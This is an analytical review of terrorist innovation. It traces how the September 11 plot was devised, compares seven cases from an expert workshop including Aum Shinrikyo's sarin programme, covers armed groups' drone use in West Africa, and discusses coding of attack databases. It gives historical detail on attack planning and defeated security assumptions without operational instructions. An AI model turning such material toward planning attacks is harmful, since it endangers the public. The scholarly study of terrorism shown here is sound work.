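Terrorist groups most resemble firms in their need for resources and skills. Both need money, training and experienced members, and suffer when those members leave. The analogy is weaker for competition. Gill and colleagues cite a business study by Golder and Tellis (1993) in which first movers still led their markets in only 4 of 50 cases, and 47 per cent of first movers failed, compared with 8 per cent of those who came second. They suggest that groups which copy Islamic State's propaganda may gain the same advantage from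 coming second. This may be true of propaganda but is doubtful for attacks, because the defender may be ready for a method by its second use.

Failure is also more dangerous for a terrorist group. A failed product loses a firm money, but a failed weapon may kill its makers, and a failed operation may lead the police to other members. Workplace psychologists advise managers to tolerate failed experiments, which seems hard to do under these conditions. Yet RAND reports that PIRA's leaders were more likely to defend units whose experiments had damaged the group than to punish them.

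Members of a clandestine group cannot leave and take their ideas to another organisation as freely as employees can, because they know names and plans that would help the police. The group therefore keeps people who might have left and gains fewer newcomers with experience from elsewhere. Volders also cites Max Abrahms, who found that members of several groups had joined to maintain social relationships rather than out of attachment to the group's goals. Members who stay for their friends may hesitate to criticise those friends' plans.

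A secret group has few outside critics because showing its plans to anyone else risks exposure, whereas firms hear from customers, auditors and the press. Cohesion, which helps a team at work, may therefore harm a secret group by leaving mistakes uncorrected.

### Illustrated more than tested

Researchers have mostly illustrated these frameworks and seldom tested them. Gill, Horgan, Hunter and Cushenbery supported theirs with examples from the history of terrorism, and Volders describes the 2016 article as theoretical. Dass relies on groups that adopted drones and does not compare them with similar groups that considered drones and rejected them. *The slow route to victory* makes a structured comparison, but of only three organisations.

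RAND has the richest material, based on published accounts, interviews with intelligence and police officers, and a workshop of about 25 practitioners and academics. But it chose its five groups partly because they were known as innovators, and it studied no poor learner in detail. It mentions a few poor learners, such as Black Star in Greece, which never went beyond two simple methods of attack. RAND also counts a change as learning only if it benefits the group, so the finding that learning makes groups more effective is partly true by definition.

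*Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* acknowledges that it is unclear which principles of creativity research apply to terrorism, because data are scarce. Some researchers have begun to code large numbers of attacks, as Logan, Damadzic and colleagues did in *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks*. Such data describe attacks better than they describe the discussions that led to them.

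Aum Shinrikyo shows why the eight characteristics need testing. The cult had money, a safe place to experiment and a committed leader, and it spent heavily on biological weapons, yet that programme largely failed. RAND attributes the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, which may well be correct. But with eight unweighted characteristics, an analyst can nearly always find one that accounts for the outcome. A fair test would rate groups on all eight before anyone knew which would innovate.

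## How the September 11 attacks were devised

The September 11 attacks took place more than five years after the plan was first proposed. For almost three of those years, the plan had no sponsor. A second half was later added and then dropped, and nobody had the eventual pilots in mind at the start. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, chapter 5 of the official US inquiry's 2004 report, gives the fullest history. Assaf Moghadam drew on it heavily in the workshop report by Rasmussen and Hafez, for a case study of how far the attacks were an innovation and what made them possible.

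Most of the evidence about the early planning comes from captured members of al-Qaeda, above all Khalid Sheikh Mohammed (KSM), who managed the plot. The Commission never met these prisoners. It read reports of their interrogations and could submit questions, but it had no say in whether or how the interrogators asked them. When it described these limits, it did not mention that CIA interrogators had coerced some of the prisoners, including KSM. A prisoner under coercion may say whatever he thinks will end it, and KSM also seems to have enjoyed being known as the author of grand plans. The Commission looked for documents and other witnesses to support his statements, but it had few for his private meetings with al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. The third man at those meetings, al-Qaeda's operations chief Mohammed Atef, died in an American air strike in November 2001.

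KSM made some of the same claims before his capture. In an interview that al-Jazeera broadcast in September 2002, he said he had proposed a suicide operation against prominent buildings in the United States. *11 September: The Plot and the Plotters*, a CIA Counterterrorist Center paper with information up to May 2003, summarises the interview. He therefore did not claim authorship only under interrogation, although the account is still his own.

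### What already existed

Somebody had already tried nearly every part of the plan:

| Part of the plan | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Hijacking for a political purpose | The PFLP, from 1968 |
| Several hijackings together | The PFLP in 1970; Sandinistas, who took three Venezuelan airliners in 1981 |
| Suicide attack | Hizballah, in the 1980s |
| Simultaneous suicide attacks | Al-Qaeda's bombings of two US embassies in East Africa in 1998 |
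| Flying an aircraft at a building | A man in Japan in 1976; Frank Corder at the White House in 1994 |
| Attacking the World Trade Center | Ramzi Yousef's bombing in 1993 |

Adam Dolnik counted 22 occasions between 1973 and 2001 on which a person or group considered flying an aircraft into a building. Moghadam found that only two of these, in 1976 and 1994, ended in a crash. Both involved a lone man in a light aircraft, and neither was terrorism. The closest terrorist precedent came in December 1994, when members of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group hijacked a French airliner and planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, but failed to reach it.

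The more direct precursor was a plot that KSM and his nephew Yousef began in the Philippines the same year. They planned to blow up twelve American jumbo jets over the Pacific within two days. Yousef had already bombed a cinema and a Philippine airliner as trials when the authorities in Manila discovered the plot. Pakistani authorities arrested Yousef in February 1995, but by then KSM was back at his government job in Qatar. The Manila plot contributed the choice of airliners and the ambition to strike many of them at nearly the same time, though it involved neither hijacking nor suicide.

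### Two routes to the idea

KSM says he learned from the 1993 bombing that explosives could be troublesome and that he needed a more novel form of attack. He and Yousef discussed what drove the American economy and settled on New York as the country's economic capital. He says they began to think of aircraft as weapons during the Manila plot, and by 1995 were speculating about attacking the World Trade Center and CIA headquarters.

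One of their associates, Abdul Hakim Murad, told Philippine interrogators in 1995 about a plan to crash a plane into CIA headquarters. According to the Commission's *Notes to Chapter 5*, KSM said he had never discussed his own idea with Murad, whom he considered a minor figure. But two associates of Yousef are unlikely to have independently chosen the same method and target at about the same time. The idea more likely circulated among them before KSM took it up. Moghadam credits Yousef with the idea, but the page he cites from the Commission's report attributes it to KSM and Yousef together.

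Atef, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, reportedly wrote a study of hijacking in 1996, while he and bin Laden were still in Sudan. He is said to have rejected the usual method of landing and trading hostages for prisoners, because al-Qaeda had no friendly country to land in and wanted mass casualties. He considered blowing up hijacked planes in flight but not crashing them into targets. The Commission is unsure that the study existed. The source for it is an intelligence report dated fifteen days after the attacks, when investigators were looking for this kind of evidence. If the study is real, al-Qaeda had rejected hijacking planes to bargain before KSM proposed an alternative.

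### A proposal without a sponsor

KSM met bin Laden and Atef at Tora Bora in Afghanistan in mid-1996. He presented several ideas for attacks, including training pilots to crash planes into buildings in the United States. He later said his original plan involved ten hijacked aircraft. Nine would hit targets on both coasts, including nuclear power plants and the tallest buildings in California and Washington State. KSM would land the tenth himself, kill the adult male passengers and deliver a speech against American support for Israel and for repressive Arab governments.

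Bin Laden listened to this proposal without much comment and asked KSM to join al-Qaeda, but KSM declined. Some accounts say that bin Laden rejected the proposal, which slightly overstates his response. The Commission's *Staff Statement 16* says he "did not yet commit himself". The Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda Had 10-Plane Plot for U.S., Report Says* (2004) described the plan as "scrapped as unfeasible", which is true of the ten planes but not of the basic idea. Bin Laden doubted that anyone could carry out such a large and complicated plan. He had also only just moved to Afghanistan, was hearing many other proposals and, in KSM's view, had not yet decided how to attack the United States.

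Like many people with an idea, KSM lacked the means to carry his out. He needed money, an organisation and people willing to die, and he later presented himself as an entrepreneur seeking venture capital. The Commission doubts that he had much choice of backer, since he never named another group that could have supplied people willing to die.

Two of his colleagues also doubted that he was especially inventive. Abu Zubaydah gave him more credit for adopting other people's improvements than for his own creativity. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, who organised the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole, said that KSM floated many general ideas but rarely conceived a specific operation. The Commission suspects that they were a little jealous. But their description fits this plan, which other people did a great deal to make feasible.

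### What changed by 1999

For the next two and a half years KSM travelled, kept up his contacts and helped al-Qaeda with computers and media work. He says the embassy bombings of August 1998 convinced him that bin Laden was serious about attacking the United States. Bin Laden approved the proposal in late 1998 or early 1999, apparently at Atef's urging, and told KSM so in Kandahar in March or April 1999. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks about two and a half years later, slightly less time than KSM had waited for approval.

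Nothing in the record suggests that KSM improved the plan much while he waited, but al-Qaeda had changed more. In February 1998 bin Laden declared that the United States would be attacked wherever possible, including on its own soil, and the embassy bombings then showed that his group could carry out simultaneous suicide attacks. By 1999 al-Qaeda was capable of a plan that had been too ambitious for it in 1996. However, KSM is the main source for this sequence, and he had an interest in describing a leader who gradually came to agree with him.

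Moghadam attributes the approval partly to a principle that al-Qaeda called "centralization of decision and decentralization of execution". Bin Laden chose the targets and the leader of each operation, and left the method to the people who would carry it out. He also heard proposals from outsiders such as KSM, which in Moghadam's view made it more likely that a good one would reach him. The argument is plausible, but this openness also brought in many proposals that were never carried out, including KSM's for attacks in Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and the Maldives. Bin Laden reportedly liked another of KSM's ideas, an air attack on the Israeli city of Eilat, but told him to concentrate on the September 11 plot first.

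### Cuts and additions

Bin Laden, Atef and KSM worked on the plan in a series of meetings near Kandahar in the spring of 1999, and dropped the tenth plane and the speech. The Commission treats the planned scene as a glimpse of KSM's vanity, with himself "as the self-cast star". It was also the most old-fashioned part of the plan, a hijacking that would end on a runway with a political statement, much as the PFLP's had. Dropping it made the plan easier to carry out and less like what people expected of hijackers.

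They also had to choose targets. *11 September: The Plot and the Plotters* mentions an original list of about thirty. KSM told al-Jazeera that al-Qaeda had considered nuclear sites but shelved the idea for fear that it might get out of control. The list from the spring meetings included the White House, the Capitol, the Pentagon and the World Trade Center. According to KSM, bin Laden wanted the White House and the Pentagon, he wanted the World Trade Center, and all three men wanted the Capitol.

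KSM next expanded the plan to East Asia. Bin Laden had picked four men for the operation, but two were Yemenis, who found it much harder than Saudis to get American visas. KSM still wanted to use them, so he split the operation in two. The Saudis would take part in the attack on the United States, while the Yemenis would hijack American airliners in East Asia and destroy them in the air at about the same time, as in the Manila plot but with suicide attackers. Bin Laden cancelled the East Asian part in the spring of 2000, evidently because he thought it would be too difficult to coordinate with the American one.

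In models of the creative process, judging ideas is a stage that comes after generating them, but the two are hard to separate in this case. Bin Laden mostly removed parts of the plan, and each cut produced a different plan that he and the others had to judge again. The largest addition was a response to a problem with visas and took little imagination.

### The people

Two of the first four men bin Laden chose, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were experienced Saudi fighters who already had American visas. They were eager, but they spoke poor English and failed to become pilots.

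Better candidates arrived by chance late in 1999, when Mohamed Atta, Marwan al-Shehhi, Ziad Jarrah and Ramzi Binalshibh came to Afghanistan from Hamburg, where they had been students. They had wanted to fight the Russians in Chechnya. Binalshibh said they changed their destination because a stranger they happened to meet on a German train put them in touch with an al-Qaeda operative. They spoke English and had lived in the West for years. Bin Laden and Atef enlisted them before KSM had met them and put Atta in charge. When American officials repeatedly refused Binalshibh a visa, he became the plot's coordinator abroad. Al-Qaeda replaced him as a pilot with Hani Hanjour, a recruit at one of its camps who turned out to have flight training.

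Workplace studies find that people usually need expertise in a field before they can have good ideas in it. The idea for the September 11 attacks came years before al-Qaeda found people with the skills to carry it out. Moghadam thinks al-Qaeda might have gone ahead with less able men if the meeting on the train had never happened, and says nobody can know how well those men would have done.

Some senior members of al-Qaeda opposed the attack in 2001. The Los Angeles Times reports that they were partly afraid of an American military response. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, who controlled the territory where the group lived, also opposed the attack at first. Bin Laden overruled the opponents in al-Qaeda, and Moghadam counts this as one of the leadership qualities that made the innovation possible. It was also poor judgment if bin Laden wanted to keep his base in Afghanistan, because his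 critics were right about the American response and the United States invaded within weeks.

Members of al-Qaeda have since said that the attacks were meant to provoke the United States. Ghana News Agency's *Al-Qaeda release book on planning for the September 11 attacks* (2022) describes a book in which Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a senior member, gives the aim as a long war of attrition. Sayf al-Adl, al-Qaeda's former military commander, also said that the attacks were meant to draw the Americans out, though he had reportedly opposed them beforehand. These explanations are a poor guide to whether the attacks were effective, because al-Qaeda's members may have chosen the purpose afterwards to fit the result. Even the physical damage went beyond the plan, since Bin Laden later said that he had hoped for only a partial collapse of the towers.

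### Rival claims to the idea

Al-Qaeda members disagree about where the idea for the attacks came from. One version begins with EgyptAir Flight 990, which a co-pilot deliberately crashed off New England on October 31, 1999. *AQAP publishes insider's account of 9/11 plot* (Long War Journal, 2016) describes an interview with Nasir al-Wuhayshi, once bin Laden's aide-de-camp, which al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch published after Wuhayshi's death. Wuhayshi said that bin Laden heard of the crash and wondered why the co-pilot had not flown into buildings.

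Power Line's *Bin Laden's secrets revealed* (2022) reports that bin Laden himself gave much the same account in a handwritten note, tracing the idea to a news report about the crash. The note was among the papers that American forces took from his house in 2011, and it appears in a book by Nelly Lahoud. According to the Hoover Institution's *Al-Qaeda's Afflictions* (2022), she wrote the first history of al-Qaeda based on a systematic reading of those papers.

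The dates conflict with this version. In an article that New Age Islam republished, Thomas Joscelyn pointed out that KSM had made his proposal by 1996 and that bin Laden had accepted it by April 1999, six months before the crash. Both dates depend largely on KSM, but they have some support. One of the four men whom bin Laden first chose had applied for an American visa earlier in 1999 to take part in an operation there. That is consistent with an approved plan, though it does not prove that the plan involved planes. Bin Laden may have remembered the crash as the origin because it made a plan he had already approved seem more vivid or practical, and he may also have wanted the credit.

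Al-Masri's book attributes the idea to a third person, an unnamed Egyptian pilot who suggested flying a civilian plane into an important target. The Washington Examiner notes that al-Masri finished the book in 2019, some two decades after the events, but he and KSM both date the planning from 1996.

*11 September: The Plot and the Plotters* credits bin Laden with the idea of using larger aircraft. In its account, KSM proposed attacking the World Trade Center with small planes full of explosives, and bin Laden asked why anyone would use an axe when he could use a bulldozer. If this is true, bin Laden supplied one of the plan's most important features as well as approving it. KSM, however, insisted to his interrogators that he had always meant to use large airliners. The CIA paper often relied on a single source or on uncorroborated reports, as it acknowledges, and nobody has settled which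 account is correct. The surviving evidence better supports the view that the plan had a shared origin than that one person invented it.

### How new was it?

The workshop's experts were right that the September 11 attacks combined hijacking with suicide attack, but the cancelled operation in East Asia would have combined the two as well. It would have destroyed airliners in flight, as happened over Lockerbie in 1988. The combination alone therefore does not explain what was new about the plan that al-Qaeda carried out.

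A better explanation is that al-Qaeda changed the purpose of a hijacking. Before 2001, according to Rasmussen and Hafez, security specialists assumed that hijackers took hostages to negotiate. So they concentrated on keeping guns and bombs off planes, because hijackers would need such weapons to control hostages through long talks. Passengers shared the assumption, and the accepted response was to cooperate and wait. Only the passengers on Flight 93 learned that the assumption was wrong in time to resist.

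The plan changed hijacking in two ways, and al-Qaeda probably did not make both changes at once. The hijackers would not bargain, which defeated the accepted response to hijackings and would have done so in East Asia as well. Flying the plane into a building then made the attack far more destructive. Atef had reportedly made the first change by 1996 without thinking of the second, which KSM brought from outside al-Qaeda.

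Neither step was historically new. The hijackers of the French airliner had thought of both in 1994, and many other people in Dolnik's 22 occasions had imagined a plane hitting a building. This is partly why the Commission later faulted the US government for a lack of imagination. The method was new mainly in that airlines, crews and passengers were not ready for it.

Moghadam identifies two innovations. The attacks were the first in which anyone hijacked several airliners and crashed them into buildings, and they were larger in scale than any earlier terrorist attack. The first innovation is real but narrow, and the second is only an increase in size, which is no more creative than Brumel's high-jump records. Moghadam places the attacks between tactical and strategic innovation, because al-Qaeda had already turned to American targets with the embassy bombings. The workshop report also calls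 them a "normative innovation", meaning a new justification, because al-Qaeda had a religious ruling that permitted the mass killing of Western civilians in return for the killing of Muslims.

The attacks are therefore a stronger example of malevolent innovation than of malevolent creativity. Many people had thought of flying an aircraft into a building, but al-Qaeda was the first group to find the money, pilots and volunteers to do it with hijacked airliners.

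### What can one case prove?

Dolnik and others have argued that terrorists often innovate to get round security measures. Moghadam observes that al-Qaeda could easily have avoided airline security by attacking something else, and that it chose airliners because it was attached to suicide attacks and to aviation as a target. This one case is enough to show that innovation does not require pressure from counter-measures. Innovation does not require a single mastermind either, unless KSM's account of himself is more accurate than it seems.

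The case cannot show what caused the innovation. Moghadam names three main preconditions: al-Qaeda's devotion to suicide attacks, bin Laden's unchallenged authority, and his habit of making decisions centrally while leaving others to carry them out. All three were present, but Moghadam looked for them knowing the outcome, and other groups may have had the same features without producing anything new. Luck also played a part, since bad weather that day could have delayed the flights and ruined the timing.

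The Manila plot is the closest comparison. KSM helped plan both it and the September 11 attacks, and both targeted several airliners. The Manila plot failed when the police discovered it, before KSM had a large organisation behind him. That is consistent with his belief that he needed al-Qaeda, but the second plot was nearly exposed too. The 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms* reports that al-Mihdhar was spotted in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, then lost as his group passed through Bangkok. If American intelligence had kept track of him, the attacks might never have happened.

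## What other cases of new attack methods have in common

A single case cannot show which of its features mattered, so researchers compare several. Rasmussen and Hafez designed their 2010 workshop as such a comparison. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored it and wanted help in anticipating "weapons of mass effect", meaning weapons that cause grave physical, economic or psychological damage. Fifteen experts took part, and they covered seven cases:

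| Date | Case | Attacker | What the experts thought was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–70 | Airliner hijackings | PFLP | A world audience, aviation as the target, foreign recruits |
| 1973 | Killing of Luis Carrero Blanco | ETA | An attack in Madrid, on the head of government |
| 1984 | Attempt on Margaret Thatcher | PIRA | A bomb in place before security measures began |
| 1995 | Tokyo subway attack | Aum Shinrikyo | Terrorist use of a chemical warfare agent |
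| 1995 | Oklahoma City bombing | Timothy McVeigh | Disputed |
| 2001 | September 11 attacks | Al-Qaeda | Hijacked airliners as weapons |
| 2005 | London bombings | A cell linked to al-Qaeda | Attackers recruited in the target country |

Rasmussen and Hafez chose these cases partly to look beyond the field's focus on Islamist groups, and partly for variety in decade, region and type of attack. Each case also had to have a mass effect, but this requirement was loose because psychological impact alone was enough. The killing of one prime minister could therefore be included along with September 11. Rasmussen and Hafez acknowledged that psychological impact is hard to measure.

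All the experts asked what had prompted each innovation, whether the pressure to innovate came from inside or outside the group, what kind of leadership and organisation the innovation needed, and when in the group's life it happened. They also asked whether anyone could have predicted it and what the case implied for forecasting. Two experts independently examined each case except Aum Shinrikyo, which Adam Dolnik covered alone.

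The pairs sometimes disagreed even about what the innovation was. For the Oklahoma City bombing, Stuart Wright pointed to the way the American far right kept adapting its ideology to new grievances, while Mark Hamm pointed to the bomb's design.

### The Popular Front's hijackings

The PFLP turned to hijacking after Israel defeated the Arab states in June 1967. Its leaders could no longer expect Arab armies to liberate Palestine, and Israel was coping well with guerrilla raids across its borders. At a meeting that year Wadie Haddad, who led the military wing, called such raids a waste of time. He proposed a few spectacular operations that would make people everywhere ask what the trouble in Palestine was. George Habash, the PFLP's leader, let him try. In July 1968 five of Haddad's recruits hijacked an Israeli El Al airliner and diverted it to Algeria.

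In September 1970 the PFLP tried to hijack three airliners bound for New York on the same day. It seized an American and a Swiss plane but failed to seize the El Al one. Israel had trained the airline's pilots to resist after the 1968 hijacking, and an armed guard was on board. Security staff had also turned away two of the four hijackers, who hijacked a Pan American flight instead. This fits the theory of decaying novelty. Two years after its first use, hijacking failed against the one airline that had prepared for it but still worked against three flights by airlines that had not.

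The PFLP landed two of the planes in Jordan, where a sympathiser soon brought a third. Haddad, who had planned the operation, moved the hostages off and blew up the empty planes in front of the press. It was the PFLP's most ambitious operation, and it won the attention he had promised. Several governments then released prisoners. But Jordan retaliated harshly and opinion abroad turned against the PFLP, so Habash decided to curb its international operations. Haddad would not accept this and left with his unit.

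### ETA and Carrero Blanco

When ETA heard that Carrero Blanco, then vice-president of the Spanish government, went to church every day, it first planned to kidnap him and exchange him for its own prisoners. In June 1973 he became head of the government and received more bodyguards. Meanwhile, burglars broke into the shop where ETA meant to hide him, and the group abandoned it for fear that the police would come. ETA's members considered shooting him, decided that this was too risky for themselves, and finally settled on explosives.

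ETA later presented the assassination as a strategic blow against the dictatorship of Francisco Franco. Rogelio Alonso, one of the two experts on the case, rejects this and calls Carrero Blanco a "target of opportunity". One of ETA's leaders at the time also said the group had only wanted to free its prisoners. ETA therefore arrived at its method by changing plans each time it met an obstacle. A historian relying only on the group's later propaganda would have wrongly credited it with foresight.

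A former member said that euphoria and arrogance after the successful killing contributed to the bombing of a Madrid café in September 1974, which killed thirteen civilians and split the group.

### PIRA and Margaret Thatcher

PIRA held Thatcher responsible for the deaths of ten republican prisoners on hunger strike in 1981, and decided to kill her before the strike was over. Revenge also suited its strategy of doing Britain so much harm that it would give up ruling Northern Ireland. In September 1984 Patrick Magee, an experienced bomb-maker, left a bomb in the Brighton hotel where the Conservative Party would hold its conference the next month. The explosion killed several people, but Thatcher survived.

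Richard English, who wrote the paper on the Brighton bombing, had trouble finding the innovation in it. PIRA had already bombed the home of a former prime minister, tried to kill the Queen and killed her cousin Lord Mountbatten. English eventually described Brighton as one more step in the constant updating that all serious terrorist groups go through. By that standard every serious group is an innovator, so the word no longer distinguishes any of them. Another participant, a veteran of counter-terrorism, argued more specifically that because the bomb was in place before the police began to secure the hotel, security services had to reconsider how early they should close off the site of a political event. On this view the timing was new, and the defender needed a new competing solution.

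### Aum Shinrikyo: ample means, poor results

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and scientific talent than most terrorist groups. Dolnik puts its resources at up to $1 billion and counts more than twenty university-trained scientists among its members. In 1990 the cult spent $7 million on an election campaign for some 25 seats in the Japanese parliament. It won 1,783 votes in the district of its leader, Shoko Asahara, fewer than the number of members eligible to vote there. Asahara decided that Aum could no longer change Japan from within. He spoke more and more of an approaching Armageddon and began to seek weapons that could kill on that scale.

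The cult first tried biological weapons, but its attacks with them apparently hurt nobody. It then spent about $30 million on a chemical programme that produced the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994, in the city of Matsumoto, its members used sarin to attack three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute. The judges survived, but seven other people died.

The Tokyo subway attack followed on March 20, 1995. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. Rasmussen and Hafez report twelve dead and several hundred injured, and say that most of the thousands who went to hospital were worried but unharmed.

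By any of these counts, the attack fell well short of its purpose. Aum had meant to kill thousands. Its more immediate aim was to stop a police raid planned for the next day, but the attack delayed the raid by only 24 hours. Police soon arrested hundreds of Aum's senior members. The method was new and deadly but barely effective, because it achieved so little of what Asahara wanted.

Explanations of the failure differ. RAND blames a lack of tacit knowledge in the biological programme. Dolnik blames Asahara's authority, which got the work started but left the scientists more anxious to please him than to exercise their own judgment. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes more broadly that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be much harder than many people have alleged.

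A later study by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues is less reassuring. According to Fox News' *Study*, they found that Aum often bungled but its persistence was the key to its success with sarin. The two readings are compatible. Even with money and scientists, the cult needed a long period of trial and error, and it had that time largely because the Japanese police were reluctant to interfere with a religious organisation.

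Asahara demanded both programmes and Aum paid for both, but only one of them killed anyone. His ambition and the group's wealth may explain why Aum tried, but they cannot explain why one attempt succeeded and the other failed.

### What the experts concluded

The cases are good evidence for the experts' view that innovation mostly comes from gradually combining existing ideas, because anyone can check the record for the earlier examples. The PFLP, for instance, combined hijacking with the older idea of taking a local conflict to an international audience.

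The support is weaker for their view that groups usually innovate to solve problems. Israel's control of its borders gave the PFLP a security problem, and electoral defeat gave Aum a political one, but a problem defined so broadly can be found behind almost any deliberate act. Dolnik's own paper fits the view badly, because it finds that counter-measures had little to do with Aum's choices and that the most important force was Asahara's fascination with apocalyptic weapons.

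The experts widely agreed that leaders matter, since in nearly every case a leader demanded, paid for or justified the new method. They could not agree on which style of leadership helps. Even for the PFLP, Yoram Schweitzer saw a centralised organisation, while Glenn Robinson saw a collective leadership. Yet according to the report's summary, experts cited four cases as evidence that central leadership with decentralised execution is a necessary condition. Four cases out of seven cannot establish that, and one of the four, Aum, is a doubtful example because Dolnik writes that its members could not easily put forward their own ideas.

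The experts gave little weight to state sponsorship, safe havens and rivalry between groups, which they accepted had helped in some cases but did not think necessary. Libya supplied PIRA with explosives. The PFLP accepted Iraqi and Soviet sponsorship in 1969, after its first hijacking had made it well known. Aum paid for its own weapons. A few cases are enough to support this conclusion, because a single innovation without a sponsor shows that a group doesn't need one.

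Rasmussen and Hafez write that the innovating organisation was large and wealthy in every case except ETA's. That is hard to reconcile with the Oklahoma City bombing, in which McVeigh acted with one accomplice, according to the official account, although both experts on the case suspected that he had more help.

### Warnings that were clear afterwards

The experts were pessimistic about spotting innovation in advance, even though they thought warnings had been possible in five of the seven cases. In the Spanish case, hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. About thirty members of ETA took part in the preparations in Madrid, and some left weapons in bars. Police arrested two of the group's leaders in the city and released them within hours. The head of the Civil Guard passed on information about a kidnapping plan to Carrero Blanco, who kept to his routine. At the time, though,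 ETA had never attacked in Madrid, and the authorities regarded it as a Basque problem.

Threats by a group's leaders and earlier attempts to use a new method were signs that recurred across the cases. Neither is much use without knowing how often no attack follows. The PFLP's rhetoric had become more violent before its first hijacking, but nothing in it suggested that aircraft would be a target. Schweitzer thought that only a source deep inside the organisation could have revealed the plan. The experts advised security services to look for signs specific to each kind of attack, but the services can do this only if they already have some idea of what the attack will be.

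Aum does not fit this pattern as well. Its members had carried out at least twenty chemical or biological attacks before the Tokyo attack, and on New Year's Day 1995 Japan's largest newspaper linked the cult to sarin. By March the police understood enough to plan a raid, and their main difficulty was acting quickly and secretly. Aum learned the date from members inside the police and attacked the day before.

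### Armed groups and commercial drones

The spread of commercial drones since the workshop shows the same gradual development on a larger scale. Dass traces the best-known programme to Islamic State, which began using drones for reconnaissance and propaganda films in 2014 and was using them for attacks by 2016. One of its imitators, the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, spent more than ten years developing a drone unit, which played a key role when the group took Damascus in 2024. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch followed in 2023, when it was in decline and wanted to improve its image.

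West Africa has the clearest recent record. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from ACLED, which monitors armed conflict. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, made its first drone attack in September 2023, on a rival militia in Mali, but neither of the two bombs exploded. By mid-November 2026 the group had carried out 187 drone attacks. Attacks by Malian separatists now called the Azawad Liberation Front bring the total to 235, across four countries.

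These figures count attacks, so they don't show how many succeeded, but they suffice to show that a failed first attempt can start a new method, as the workshop's experts had warned. Many of the targets were soldiers in a civil war, and not everyone would call attacks on them terrorism.

It is unclear what part state help played in this. A spokesman for the separatists told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians, who were fighting Russia and wanted to hurt its forces in Mali, had trained the group in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. JNIM, an ally of the separatists, may have benefited from the training, but the reporters could not establish whether it had, and JNIM was using attack drones before the separatists first did so in July 2024. Islamic State relied on its own network, sending thirteen trainers from the Middle East to its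 West African branch.

Drones are also hard to reconcile with the simple idea that attack methods become less effective as their novelty fades. Armies in the region have known about drones for three years, yet attacks have become more frequent. Mali's foreign minister said in November 2026 that adapting to drones had become a critical issue for the army. Knowing about the method has not been enough, because a drone costs a few hundred dollars and can threaten equipment worth millions. Allen (2026) argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that governments will need several layers of defence. The attackers are adapting too. Dass reports that armed groups in the Sahel already use a type of drone first introduced in the war in Ukraine to get round counter-measures.

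*Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some analysts think jihadi groups can no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as September 11, but that new technologies create equally dangerous threats. The first claim is consistent with the African record, where groups have made many small attacks with cheap equipment. The second needs other evidence, because success against overstretched armies in the Sahel is a poor guide to what the same groups could do in Europe or the United States.

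### The missing failures

Rasmussen and Hafez chose cases in which innovation had occurred, and most were spectacular. Social scientists call choosing cases by the outcome to be explained "selecting on the dependent variable." It is a reasonable way to find possible causes, and they said they were building a theory, not testing one. But it cannot show what separates innovators from other groups.

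To see why, suppose that ten out of a hundred armed groups innovate and that eight of the ten have a domineering leader. If 72 of the other 90 groups also have one, the proportion is 80 per cent among both innovators and non-innovators, and domineering leaders make no difference. If only 18 of the 90 have one, the proportion among non-innovators is 20 per cent, and such leaders look important. Someone who studied only the ten innovators would see the same thing in both situations.

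The workshop's findings about leadership, ideology and wealth all have this weakness. Many groups with forceful leaders and extreme ideologies have kept using guns and ordinary bombs. Rasmussen and Hafez acknowledge that the factors they identified could well be present in cases that produced no innovation, so they call for studies of failures. They also recommend studying more cases from developing countries, and whole campaigns, where small changes are easier to see. A study of JNIM's campaign, for example, would include the two bombs that did not explode.

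Some of the missing failures occurred within the famous cases. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that most writing on the cult covers its successful chemical attacks or its strangeness, and that its biological programme has had far less attention, presumably in part because information is scarce. Danzig's team addressed this by interviewing senior members, some on death row. Few other failed projects have left so many people willing to describe them.

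## How often attackers innovate, measured in attack and crime records

Large attack records give a better idea of how common innovation is than studies of famous attacks, because researchers picked the famous attacks for being innovative. The records also include thousands of attacks that hardly anyone remembers. Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, in *Predicting Novel Terrorism* (2024), examined 93,110 attacks from 2005 to 2016 and classed 3,111 of them, or 3.3 per cent, as novel. The figure would change with a different definition of novelty.

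### Coding an attack

Lampe and colleagues used the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers compile largely from news reports. They counted an attack as novel if the database showed no earlier attack since 1970 with the same combination of weapon, attack type, target type and country. They give September 11 as an example. Hijackings, vehicles used as weapons, and attacks on private citizens and businesses had all occurred before, but not together in the United States.

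A computer can apply this rule consistently, but it counts some imitation as novelty. A method that has been common for years in one country counts as novel when someone first uses it in a neighboring country, where it is new only to the defenders. The rule also misses new ideas that don't change the category, such as a new way of getting a familiar weapon past the guards.

People can instead read accounts of each attack and rate it. In *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, attacks high in novelty were those that took a lot of planning and used a weapon or method unique at the time. They were more likely to involve explosives, partly because most explosives require expertise and coordination. Including planning in the rating comes close to measuring effort, so a carefully planned copy of an earlier attack might score too high.

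Relevance, or how well the attack served its purpose, is harder to rate because the rater must first decide what the purpose was. The database records each attack as a success or a failure, but it counts 90 per cent of attacks by known groups as successful, so this measure does little to distinguish between them. Death tolls are also a poor guide if the attackers mainly wanted publicity.

The choice of questions also affects the result. A 2017 conference paper, *Cultural Potency and Unique Proficiency*, coded 3,569 attacks for signs of malevolent innovation and found two underlying factors, whereas *Measuring Tactical Innovation* found three.

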